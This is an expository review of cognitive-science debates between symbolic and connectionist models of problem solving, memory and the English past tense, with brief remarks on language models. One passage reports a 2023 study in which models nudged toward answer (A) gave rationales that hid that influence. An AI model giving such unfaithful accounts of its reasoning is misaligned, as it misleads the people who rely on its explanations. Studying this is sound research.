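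A person multiplying on paper behaves much like a production system, since what is on the page prompts an action that changes the page. Rumelhart and colleagues disagree with Newell and Simon about where the symbols are and where they come from. Classical theorists suppose that the mind itself works with structured symbols, while Rumelhart and colleagues suppose that people learn to use symbols from their culture, as they learn to use other tools. That would help to explain why long division takes years of schooling while understanding a sentence does not. It leaves open how anyone invents a notation, which Rumelhart and colleagues admitted might require a kind of abstract thinking their account did not cover. They also said that goals could be patterns of activation that influence each step, but they did not show a network managing a stack of subgoals.

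### Sudden insight and long chains of steps

The theory of heuristic search explains how people search a problem space, but not how they arrive at that space. Simon and Newell gave the example of working out how many matches are needed in a knockout tennis tournament with 109 players. Searching through the possible draws is hopeless, but a person who notices that each match eliminates one player knows at once that there must be 108 matches, because all but one player must be eliminated.

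The Gestalt psychologists had studied insight for decades. According to Ohlsson, their main observation was that people and animals sometimes fail at a problem and then solve it without trial and error. They explained this by a restructuring of the problem but never said how restructuring works. Simon and Newell replied that steadily growing knowledge could still produce a sudden feeling of insight. In 1987, however, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people every few seconds how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose gradually on algebra problems but stayed low on insight problems until just before the answer. People solving insight problems therefore do not seem to have the sense of "getting warmer" that hill climbing relies on, although they might be making progress without knowing it.

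Simon and Newell conceded that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers about where problem spaces come from. They cited a program by Tom Williams that could read simplified instructions for a card or board game and then play it legally, if not well. They rejected the idea that choosing a problem space is the only hard part of solving a problem, since people who have solved one letter puzzle do not find the next one trivial.

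Connectionism can explain the suddenness of insight more easily than symbolic accounts can, because a network may stay near one interpretation and then switch quickly to another. But something has to push it out of the old interpretation, and its units must be able to represent the new one. A network whose units stand for possible draws of a tennis tournament will not settle on the idea of counting losers to find the number of matches.

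Long chains of dependent steps are a more serious problem for networks that settle. In DONALD + GERALD, exchanging the correct values of N and B makes only one of the sum's six columns wrong. A network that tries to satisfy as many constraints as possible might settle in this state, although it does not solve the puzzle. To settle on a whole solution to the Tower of Hanoi at once, a network would need a separate set of units for the disks' positions after each move, which means seven sets for three disks and 31 for five. People do not need these copies because they can make a move and look at the pegs.

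### Networks that write out their steps

Language models now use text as Rumelhart and colleagues thought people used paper, to store intermediate results. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps that depend on one another it can carry out before it produces the next word. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for the words that follow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave school-level arithmetic problems to a model with 540 billion weights. It solved about 18% when the example problems in its input showed only answers, and about 57% when they also showed the steps. Later models learned by trial and error to write much longer chains of reasoning.

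By 2026 such systems were settling open questions in mathematics. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, reports that the proof passed a check in Lean, a symbolic program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules. A counterexample to another old conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, came from work with the AI model Fable. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. So these networks can narrow an enormous search, the role Newell and Simon assigned to heuristics, and can sustain long chains of dependent steps. The argument that people must have built-in symbols because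 networks are incapable of such reasoning therefore no longer holds.

This does not show that people reason in the same way. These models learned from far more text than anyone could read, including a great deal of mathematics, and Lean guarantees that the proofs it accepts are correct, a guarantee no human train of thought has. The steps a model writes may also not be the ones that produced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on a new question, and justified the choice with reasons that did not mention the pattern. Transcripts of people thinking aloud might be misleading in a similar way, which is one reason Newell and Simon wanted a program that reproduced the whole path to a solution.

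In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three people whose brain damage had left them unable to tell from grammar alone who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The man killed the lion". They could still distinguish 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and work out sums with brackets. This is evidence against the idea that all step-by-step reasoning is a kind of inner speech. But the sums were written down, so the result does not rule out the broader proposal that such reasoning depends on external symbols.

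## Memory

Classical theorists think that memory works somewhat like a sum written on paper, which stays in place until someone erases it. In their view, items go into a store that is separate from the process that uses them, and the process reads them back when it needs them. Connectionists think that lasting memories have no places of their own, because storing each one adjusts the same set of weights.

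### Separate stores

In 1968 the psychologists Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed that people have three kinds of memory store. One of them, the sensory register, holds an accurate image of what a person has just seen for only several hundred milliseconds. People who glimpse a grid of letters can usually write down about six letters. If a signal immediately after the display tells them which row to report, they report that row well, so the whole grid must be available for a moment.

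The short-term store contains what the person is currently thinking about. Words in it fade within about 15 to 30 seconds unless the person keeps repeating them, as people do with a telephone number. The long-term store is more or less permanent, although later learning can change its contents or make them hard to retrieve.

Atkinson and Shiffrin compared the stores to a computer's hardware, and a person's strategies, such as repeating a number or searching for a name, to the programs written for it. In their model, information is copied between stores, so a telephone number that reaches the long-term store also stays in the short-term store until it fades there. They called the short-term store "working memory", which is also the term for the store that a production system's rules read and write.

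Wixted (2023), in *Atkinson and Shiffrin's (1968) influential model overshadowed their contemporary theory*, points out that textbooks often describe a simpler model than the one Atkinson and Shiffrin proposed, and then report that later research refuted it. For example, psychologists came to believe that people hold words and images in different short-term stores, but Atkinson and Shiffrin had already allowed for this.

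Their best evidence came from patients whom the psychologist Brenda Milner had studied. Surgeons had removed tissue on both sides of the brain, around a deep structure called the hippocampus. The patients could still repeat a string of digits, keep words in mind for minutes by rehearsing them, and use skills they had learned before the operation, but they could add almost nothing new to long-term memory. Wixted describes a later patient, EP, who could easily repeat a list of four words but did not recognise a laboratory manager after about 200 meetings.

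Such cases are good evidence that short-term and long-term memory depend on different parts of the brain. They do not show that either store contains symbols, because a network can also hold an item briefly as a pattern of activation and permanently as a change in its weights.

### Recalling a memory by completing it

A computer normally finds an item in memory by its address, a number that gives the item's location. People usually recall an item from part of its content. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the example of a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. An ideal memory could retrieve the full reference from "Wannier" and the year, or even from the misspelling "Vannier".

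A network of four units can do this on a small scale. Each unit has an activation of 1 or −1 and a connection to every other unit. To store the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), one sets the weight between each pair of units to the product of their activations in the pattern. Two units with the same activation get a weight of 1, and two with opposite activations get −1:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
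|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | – | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | −1 | – | −1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | −1 | – | −1 |
| Unit 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | – |

Suppose the network now receives (1, 1, 1, −1), in which the second unit is wrong. That unit's net input is

(−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −3

A unit with a negative net input takes the activation −1, so the second unit changes to the correct value. The first and third units each have a net input of 1 and the fourth has −1, so these units stay as they are. The network has recalled the whole pattern from a damaged copy without using an address or a search.

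A second pattern is stored by adding its products to the same weights. If the second pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1), the weights between units 1 and 4 and between units 2 and 3 become −2, and the others cancel to 0. Both patterns are now stable, although they share the same weights. But four units are too few to recall two patterns reliably. The input (1, 1, 1, −1) differs from each stored pattern in one place, and the network settles on the first pattern if unit 2 changes first and on the second if unit 3 does.

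Hopfield found that a network can store random patterns numbering about 15% of its units before recall becomes badly unreliable, so larger networks can store more. A network of 100 units almost always recalled five stored patterns exactly. When it stored 15, it recalled about half with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. Storing still more makes every memory irretrievable. Hopfield's remedy was to limit how large each weight could grow, so that new memories gradually overwrite old ones, which is closer to ordinary forgetting.

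Later networks of this type can store far more. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues described one whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of units, and showed that its update rule is essentially the attention operation in transformers. However, it gains this capacity by keeping each stored pattern as a separate list of numbers, which makes it more like a classical store.

Production systems, like networks that superimpose their memories, recall by content, finding rules and facts that match a cue. However, the designer of a symbol system has to add a procedure for handling partial or faulty cues, whereas Hopfield's network handles them because of how it stores memories.

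### Generalisations from individuals

People remember individuals, but they also know what is typical of a group. One explanation is that memory stores the generalisation separately, for example as a description of the typical gang member. McClelland (1981), in *Retrieving General and Specific Information from Stored Knowledge of Specifics*, objected that memory could hardly contain every generalisation a person might want, and that a theory of this kind would still have to include an account of how the stored ones got there.

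McClelland's alternative was a network that stores information about 27 members of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It has one unit for each person and one for each name, gang, age group, level of education, marital status and occupation. Each person's unit and the units for that person's properties excite one another. Units for competing properties, such as "married" and "single", inhibit one another, and so do units for different people. *Interactive Activation and Competition*, a textbook chapter on such networks, explains that this inhibition enlarges small differences, because a unit with slightly more support suppresses its rivals more than they suppress it.

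To retrieve what the network stores about the Jets, one activates the "Jets" unit. This excites the units for all 15 Jets, which excite the units for their properties. After about 200 cycles, the units for "in their 20s", "junior high school education" and "single" each have an activation of about 0.66. The units for the three occupations, burglar, bookie and pusher, are each at about 0.33, because there are five Jets in each occupation. Nine Jets are in their twenties, nine left education after junior high school and nine are single. The network therefore retrieves the properties of a typical Jet, although no individual Jet has all three.

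The same network can handle queries that nobody planned for. Activating "in their 20s" and "junior high school education" together also activates "Jets" and "burglar", which are true of all four people who fit that description. The network can also fill in missing information. When McClelland removed the link between a Jet called Lance and the "burglar" unit and then activated Lance's name, the "burglar" unit still became active, because the units for John, Jim and George, who resemble Lance and are all burglars, had become active too.

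Such guesses are useful but can be wrong. Lance is married, but the "divorced" unit also became somewhat active because Jim and George are divorced. Stronger inhibition between the units for different people prevents both the guesses and the errors, since Lance's unit then suppresses the others. People can usually tell what they know about somebody from what they assume, but this network has no way to mark the difference.

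The network shows that generalisations need not be stored, but a classical theorist could accept that. Because it has a separate unit for each person, the network is in effect a set of records with a good way of consulting them, and a symbol system could compute the same averages from those records. A network that does superimpose its memories, in one set of shared weights, has a more serious problem.

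### When new learning erases old

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on simple addition in two stages. The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and learned by backpropagation. Three neighbouring units represented each digit, so the codes for 3 and 4, for example, shared two units. McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 sums that involve a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that involve a 2.

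*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that the network's score on the ones addition problems fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos, and to 30% after two runs. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the score fell to 20% within five runs and to 1% after five more, and that by 15 runs the network could not answer any of the original problems.

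In a 1959 experiment, Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had people learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learn a new adjective for each of the same nonsense words. Memory for the first list declined gradually as people learned the second. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a connectionist network a task modelled on this one, it lost the first list abruptly.

This is an extreme form of the interference that comes with shared weights, because learning the twos changes the weights that store the ones and does nothing to preserve them. French points out that this sharing also lets networks generalise and tolerate damage, so the problem is hard to remove without losing those benefits. French trained a network so that each item activated only a few hidden units. This reduced the interference as long as there were not too many items, but networks with such sparse codes tend to generalise less well.

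Hetherington and Seidenberg argued that the forgetting was less complete than it looked. They repeated the experiment with nearly the same sums and found a similar loss. After 40 runs through the twos, the network got only 12.5% of the ones right. They then trained it on a mixture of the ones and the threes, which were new. It got 86.3% of the ones right after three runs and 97.5% after five, and it relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes. So the weights still held some trace of the old sums. Hetherington and Seidenberg also objected that children do not learn arithmetic in separate blocks, with no practice of earlier sums.

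These are fair objections to the arithmetic example, but they do not explain the experiment with nonsense words, in which people did learn in blocks and still remembered much of the first list. According to French, later work also found cases in which networks kept no trace of what they had learned first.

Some animals may forget the way networks do. Rats can learn to press a lever when food is due, for example 40 seconds after a signal. If they learn a 40-second delay and then an 8-second delay, they relearn the first no faster than they learned the second. Rats that learned both delays together can later switch quickly between them. French notes that a simple backpropagation network would behave in almost exactly this way.

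### A fast store and a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic interference by having two learning systems. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly by changing shared weights a little at a time, which lets it pick up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus learns individual events quickly, using sparse patterns that overlap little, so new memories rarely disturb old ones. The hippocampus then repeatedly reinstates recent memories in the neocortex, changing the neocortical connections slightly each time.

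Their example was a network that already knew facts about several plants and animals and had to learn about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. Training on the penguin alone taught the network quickly but damaged what it knew about other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the familiar examples, the network learned more slowly and the damage almost disappeared. In the brain, the hippocampus would supply this mixing by repeatedly reinstating memories, for instance during sleep. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton had found that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fired together while it explored tended to fire together again when it slept.

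The 1995 theory also explains why people who lose the hippocampus often forget the last few months or years before the injury but remember their distant past. According to the theory, the neocortex had not yet absorbed the recent memories, while the old ones no longer needed the hippocampus. Atkinson and Shiffrin's model has one long-term store and does not predict this pattern. In both theories information passes from one store to another, but Atkinson and Shiffrin thought of this as copying an item, whereas in the 1995 theory one network trains another.

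Several findings have forced changes to the 1995 theory. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues trained rats for weeks to find particular flavours of food in particular places. The rats could then learn a new flavour and place in a single trial, and they still remembered it if the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. So the neocortex can absorb some things quickly. McClelland replied in 2013 that interference arises when new information conflicts with existing knowledge, and that networks of the kind used in 1995 can quickly learn information that fits their earlier training without much harm to what they have already learned. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) built this into an updated theory. They also suggested that the hippocampus can replay the experiences that matter most to the animal's goals more often than would be expected by chance.

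Other evidence is harder to reconcile with this account. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life and who could barely remember daily events. They had still learned to speak and read, and acquired roughly normal factual knowledge at ordinary schools. That should be very difficult if the neocortex depends on the hippocampus to learn. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch argued the same year that people always need the hippocampus to recall an event in detail, however long ago it happened.

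People do not always need mixed practice. In 2018 Timo Flesch and colleagues taught people two rules for sorting pictures of trees, one about the leaves and one about the branches. People who practised one rule and then the other did better on a later mixed test than people who had practised both together. Ordinary neural networks do better after mixed practice. Replay might explain why people can cope with learning one rule at a time, but not why they benefit from it.

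*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that deep networks still almost completely lack the human ability to learn one thing after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Language models avoid much of this problem because their training mixes text on all subjects, and because a trained model can use new information in its input without changing its weights. The input and the weights resemble a fast memory store and a slow one, but the new information does not reach the weights unless somebody trains the model again.

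### Does the brain need addresses?

The psychologist Randy Gallistel and the mathematician Adam King think interference results from a more basic mistake. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), they argued that brains must contain a memory like a computer's, with addresses where a process can write a value and later read it back.

Their argument starts from what animals can do. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then walks straight home. To do this it must keep a running total of the distance and direction it has travelled. Scrub jays hide worms and peanuts and remember what they hid, where and when. In experiments by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, jays looked for worms, their favourite, if they had hidden the food four hours earlier. After about five days, when the worms would have rotted, they looked for the peanuts. A jay therefore seems to store the time when it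 hid food and later combine it with the current time.

A system without a readable memory could work out how long ago something was hidden if it had a separate state for every case. Covering each combination of a hiding day and a search day within one year would take 365 × 365, or 133,225, states. A system that can read two stored numbers and subtract one from the other needs only one procedure. It also has to find the right two numbers, and Gallistel and King argued that it must therefore have addresses.

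Gallistel and King also argued that connection strengths are unsuited to such a memory. Many experiences contribute to each weight, and a later process cannot recover their separate contributions from the total, as with the weight of −2 in the four-unit network. They concluded that neuroscientists have yet to find the brain's memory mechanism, and thought it might lie in molecules inside neurons.

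A network can recover separate memories from mixed weights even if no single weight separates them, as the four-unit network did with its two patterns. But the network recovers a pattern it has been given before, while the ant has to produce a total that it may never have had before and update it at every step.

Another reply is that networks can learn to use their activations as a readable memory. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable could take its value from another. It answered over 99.9% of new questions correctly. This refutes the view that a network must have an addressable memory built in, but Gallistel and King could still say that the network succeeded by acquiring the kind of memory they had called for.

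Some evidence from animals favours symbolic accounts. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues repeatedly stimulated two inputs to single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets, with a fixed delay between them. The cells learned to pause their firing at about the right time after the first stimulus. Because the stimulation carried no information about timing, the researchers concluded that each cell stored the interval internally. In 2022 Ioannis Pisokas and colleagues cooled ants that were on their way home until they fell into a coma. After waking, the ants still set off in the right direction but did not walk far enough. Circulating neural activity could not have survived the cooling, so the memory probably depends on some molecular process. But the researchers' best explanation for the shortened walk was that several groups of neurons share the memory and that all their values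 had shrunk in proportion. This is closer to a distributed representation than to a number stored at an address.

Patterns of activity might also serve as addresses. In 2024 Selmaan Chettih, Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus of chickadees, which also hide food. Each time a bird hid a seed, a small set of cells fired in a combination unique to that event, and the same combination fired again when the bird came back for the seed. Chettih and colleagues called these combinations barcodes and found that they were separate from the hippocampal activity that represents the bird's location. A network could link each barcode to what the bird hid by ordinary changes in its connections. The recordings do not show how a bird would read out a quantity such as the time since hiding, so that part of the argument remains unanswered.

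### How monkeys hold a sequence

Neuroscientists know more about how the brain holds a short list for a few seconds. In 2022 Yang Xie, Liping Wang and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while monkeys memorised a sequence of locations and reproduced it after a delay.

Large, overlapping groups of the monkeys' neurons took part in remembering the first and second locations. But the researchers could split the overall pattern of activity into a sum of simpler patterns, one for each position in the sequence. A toy example with two neurons shows how this works. Suppose the first neuron's activity is the sum of two remembered numbers, and the second neuron's is the first number minus the second. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the activities are 4 and 2. Half the sum of the activities gives back the first number, and half their difference gives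 back the second. Both neurons carry information about both numbers, but the right combination of their activities recovers either one.

Mathematicians call such a set of combinations a subspace. Xie and colleagues found one subspace for each place in the order, and the same subspaces held the locations in sequences new to the monkeys. In this respect the subspaces behave like the labelled boxes of a classical store, where any location can go into the "first" box or the "second" and remain the same location.

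Later studies from the same laboratory examined how items enter these subspaces. In *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex* (Chen et al., 2024), monkeys recalled sequences forwards or backwards. Each location first entered a common sensory subspace, then passed to the memory subspace for the place in the order that the task required. When a monkey made a mistake, activity in the memory subspaces predicted what it would wrongly recall.

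In *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, Tian, Chen and colleagues showed monkeys a sequence, then a cue to keep its order or reverse it. When the order had to change, the items moved between subspaces in two steps, using two extra, temporary subspaces. A program that swaps the values of two variables also needs temporary storage, because writing the first value over the second would destroy the second.

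Brain rhythms may help keep the positions in a sequence separate. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, found that the timing of neurons' firing relative to the theta rhythm, a wave of several cycles a second, was related to the subspace for a particular position in the sequence. The relation held for sequences of two and three items, but broke down on trials where the monkeys made errors.

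These results suggest that a brain can combine readable places with distributed activity. A process can write to the places and move their contents, and each place consists of activity in neurons that also serve the others. But the monkeys had practised extensively on sequences of only a few locations, so training may have created these subspaces, much as it did in the transformer of Wu and colleagues. A bird that hides thousands of seeds and finds them months later needs far more places, and they must last longer than any pattern of activity.

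## Rules and exceptions: the English past tense

A network can store a general pattern and the cases that fit it in one set of weights. The English past tense became the standard test of whether the same weights can also store the exceptions.

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", as in "walk, walked", and people effortlessly extend the pattern to new verbs. About 180 verbs are irregular, as in "sing, sang" or "go, went", and a speaker has to have heard "went" to know it. The regular forms seem to come from a rule and the irregular ones from memory. Pinker points out in *Words and Rules* that the two kinds are unusually well matched for comparison. "Walked" and "sang" are both single words, have the same grammatical role, and place an event in the past, so none of these features could explain a difference in how people process them.

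In 1958 Jean Berko showed that children who hear an invented verb, such as "rick", tend to give "ricked" as its past tense. Children also say "goed" and "breaked", which they are unlikely to have copied from adults. Many use "went" correctly at first, later say "goed" as well, and finally settle on "went". The obvious explanation was that they memorise a few words, discover the rule, apply it too widely and then learn the exceptions.

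### The 1986 network

Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) describes a network that converts the sounds of a verb's stem, such as "walk", into the sounds of its past tense. Each of its 460 input units connects to each of its 460 output units, which makes 211,600 weights. The network has no hidden units and no separate store for irregular verbs.

A set of active units has no order, so "pit" and "tip" would look the same if each unit stood for one sound. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore used a scheme from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren that breaks a word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" becomes #kA, kAm and Am#, where A is the vowel and # marks the edge of the word. But with 35 sounds, the scheme would require more than 40,000 triples and about two billion connections.

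Instead, they described each sound by four features, such as whether it is a vowel and where in the mouth the speaker makes it. Each unit stands for a combination of three features, one from each sound in a triple. For example, one unit turns on for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, such as the K and M in "came". They kept 460 of the 1,210 possible combinations. Each triple turns on 16 units and most of the units for similar combinations, so what the network learns about one verb spreads to verbs that sound like it.

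They took 506 verbs and divided them by how common they are:

| Group | Regular | Irregular | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most common | 2 | 8 | 10 rounds of training on their own, then 190 with the next group |
| 410 of medium frequency | 334 | 76 | 190 rounds of training |
| 86 rarer verbs | 72 | 14 | Testing only |

The training set had 420 verbs, although the chapter's summary gives the number as 460. The network learned using a version of the simple error-correction rule for networks without hidden units.

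### How the network reproduced "goed"

Rumelhart and McClelland used a much smaller network, with eight input and eight output units, to explain what they expected to happen. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two and switches 7 and 8, so 2, 5, 8 gives 2, 5, 7. The only exception among the 18 possible patterns is 1, 4, 7, which stays the same.

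They first trained this network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each. Each output unit was then right close to 90% of the time, since two examples aren't enough to show which one follows the rule. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. Within ten rounds it was swapping the 7 for an 8 in the exception too, because the regular patterns outnumbered it by 17 to 1. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, but after 500 it was nearly always right. By then input units 1 and 4 could outweigh unit 7 together but not alone, so learning the exception didn't disrupt the regular patterns that contain only one of them.

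The verb network followed the same pattern. After ten rounds of training, it did well on the ten common verbs. When the other 410 were added, its performance on the common irregular verbs fell. Until about round 30, forms such as "gived" and "gaved" were together stronger than "gave". The correct forms then slowly recovered, and by the end of training the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

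These strengths come from a contest between candidates that Rumelhart and McClelland supplied, each scored by how much of the output pattern it accounted for. They estimated that letting the network produce any string of sounds throughout training would have taken more than three years of computer time.

The network also matched children in some finer details. Preschool children tend to leave verbs that end in T or D unchanged in the past tense, as with "hit", and the network developed the same tendency. Both added "-ed" to verbs like "blow" more often than to verbs like "feel" and "catch". Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that this was because "felt" and "caught" already end in T, as many regular past tenses do, and so conflict less with the regular pattern. Older children make relatively more errors like "wented", which add "-ed" to the irregular past, and the network's errors shifted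 in that direction.

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), answered that much of this success did not depend on using a network. They sketched a symbolic learner that notes a candidate rule for each verb it meets, such as "change the vowel of 'speak' to that of 'spoke'", and merges candidates that make the same change. Each rule gains strength whenever another verb fits it, and the rules compete to produce an answer. Such a learner would also get irregular verbs right at first and later overextend "-ed". The network had shown that the "goed" stage, which had looked like proof of a rule, could arise without one. Since a rule-based learner could also produce it, the stage was not evidence against rules either.

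### Four objections and the replies

Pinker and Prince then criticized the network as a theory of English, beginning with its code, which represents words as sets of sound triples. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which contain the same triples, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt", which sound alike, share no triples at all. The code also makes reversing every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easy to learn as copying it, though no language forms words by reversal. Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed only that the code was good enough for the 500 or so most common English verbs, but it is hard to accept as an account of how people represent words.

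Later modellers dropped the original scheme for encoding words. Some gave each consonant and vowel of a syllable its own slot, and more recent networks read a word one sound at a time. But a better code answers only part of the objection. The choice between the endings in "walked", "jogged" and "patted" follows a sound pattern that also appears in adjectives such as "hooked", "horned" and "one-handed", and a parallel pattern governs plurals. A rule system can state such a pattern once, whereas separate networks for each kind of word would each have to learn it.

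The next objection concerned new verbs. For six of the 72 regular verbs that were not in its training, including "jump" and "soak", the network gave no answer strong enough to pass the threshold for counting. For 18 others an error passed the threshold, sometimes alongside the correct form. The errors included "typeded" for "type", "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". Rumelhart and McClelland reported that the correct form passed the threshold for 60 of the 66 verbs that got any answer. Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures out of 72, or 20 excluding errors that a person might make. Both counts are accurate, and they differ because Pinker and Prince counted a verb as a failure if an error passed the threshold, even when the correct form did too.

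Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that Berko's young children gave the regular form for only 51% of invented verbs. Adults, however, have no trouble with the past tense of "soak". Pinker and Prince traced the network's failures to its lack of a symbol that stands for any verb stem, whatever its sounds. The rule "add -ed to the stem" applies to "soak" because "soak" is a verb, while the network could produce the past tense only if it had been trained on enough verbs that sounded similar. Networks with hidden units did better, but some of the later models only chose from a short list of changes, such as "add -ed". A separate process then had to copy the stem and attach the ending, and critics could fairly call that a rule.

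The model's weakest point was its training schedule. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80% at round 11, exactly when the errors began. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that a child's vocabulary grows explosively at some point, and that the new verbs are mostly regular. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children and found that regular verbs made up about half of the children's verbs at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. Errors with nouns also begin without such a jump. English plurals are overwhelmingly regular from the start, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots".

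Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman showed in 1991 that the jump in vocabulary was unnecessary. They trained a network with hidden units on a fixed set of invented verbs modelled on English, and it still got individual verbs right, then wrong, then right again. This matches children's behaviour better than a general collapse would. In 1992 Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues found that a typical child adds "-ed" to irregular verbs only about 2.5% of the time, so most children don't go through a long period of preferring "gived" to "gave", as the 1986 network did.

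The most fundamental objection concerned homophones. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". "Ring" becomes "ringed" when an army surrounds a city, and "fly" becomes "flied" when a baseball player flies out. A network whose only input is the sound of the stem must give homophones the same past tense. Pinker and Prince argue that the past tense depends on the word's identity and history, because "ring" in the sense of surround comes from a noun, and nouns have no irregular past tense to pass on. A difference in meaning alone does not explain such cases, since "go" and "come" keep "went" and "came" even in far-fetched idioms.

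In their 2002 review *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson replied that leaving out meaning had been a simplification. They cited a 1999 network by Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg that has a unit for each verb's meaning as well as units for its sounds. This lets the network tell "ring" from "wring", though a unit for each verb looks a good deal like the dictionary entry that Pinker and Prince had asked for. They also cited experiments by Michael Ramscar in which people read about an invented verb, "frink". People tended to give "frank" as the past tense if the story suggested drinking, and were more likely to say "frinked" if it suggested blinking. Whether they thought the verb came from a noun made no difference. This is good evidence that meaning affects the choice, which the idea of a sealed-off rule does not predict.

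### Words and rules

Pinker's words-and-rules theory combines an associative memory, like a network's, with a rule. People store irregular past tenses in this memory as words. Similar verbs support one another there, so people sometimes extend a pattern to other verbs. Children occasionally say "brang", and many students who have to guess the past tense of "spling" offer "splang" or "splung". Regular past tenses come from the rule, which adds "-ed" to any verb, however strange, unless memory supplies a past tense and blocks it.

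The theory predicts that memory effects should appear in irregular verbs and mostly be absent from regular ones. Reaction times seemed to support this. Sandeep Prasada, Pinker and William Snyder timed how quickly people could say the past tense of a verb they saw. With irregular verbs, people were 16 to 29 milliseconds faster if the past tense was a common one. With regular verbs, the difference was under 2 milliseconds. But a single network can produce the same result. Every regular verb trains the weights that all the others use, so the frequency of any one matters little, while "sang" depends on weights that few other verbs train. Later experiments also found that people recognise common regular forms faster than rare ones. The theory allows for this, since it holds only that people need not store regular forms, but reaction times are then a poor way to choose between the two accounts.

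The German plural looked like a better test. In English the regular pattern is also the most frequent, so a network might learn it from frequency alone. German has several plural endings, and "-s" occurs on only about 7% of nouns. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues argued in 1995 that Germans nevertheless use it as the default, for surnames, foreign words and unusual-sounding nouns. In reply, McClelland and Patterson cited a study by Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa, which tested several of the situations that should call for the default and found that people used "-s" unevenly. For example, two members of the Mann family are "Manns", but two girls called Ulrike can be "Ulriken". This unevenness weakens the case that "-s" is the default, but it does not explain why such a rare ending spreads at all.

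If separate systems handle regular and irregular verbs, brain damage should sometimes impair one kind more than the other. Michael Ullman and colleagues described a patient with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere whose speech was halting and lacked many grammatical endings. The patient gave the right past tense for 69% of irregular verbs, 20% of regular ones and 5% of invented ones. McClelland, Patterson and others suspected that such patients did worse on regular verbs because the past tenses were harder to pronounce. The "-ed" ending often adds a consonant to the end of a word. They found ten patients with the same kind of difficulty, who at first got 37% of irregular and 20% of regular verbs right. On a new list that matched the two kinds for complexity of sound, they got 26% of irregular and 29% of regular verbs right. Early reports described an inherited disorder in one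 British family as a defect of regular endings, but researchers who used longer and better-matched lists found that it affected both kinds equally.

The reverse pattern is better established. People who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings have particular trouble with irregular verbs. The words-and-rules account attributes this to damaged memory. In Joanisse and Seidenberg's network, it happens because meaning helps keep irregular verbs from being treated as regular. Since both accounts can explain the impairment, it cannot decide between them.

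Brain imaging studies have run into similar problems. In 1996 Jeri Jaeger and colleagues reported that regular and irregular verbs activated partly different areas. Critics objected that the volunteers had produced the two kinds of verb in separate blocks, so they could prepare to add "-ed" throughout the regular block. Ten years later Rutvik Desai and colleagues found a region of the left temporal lobe that responded more to regular verbs, but the difference disappeared when they matched the verbs for complexity of sound.

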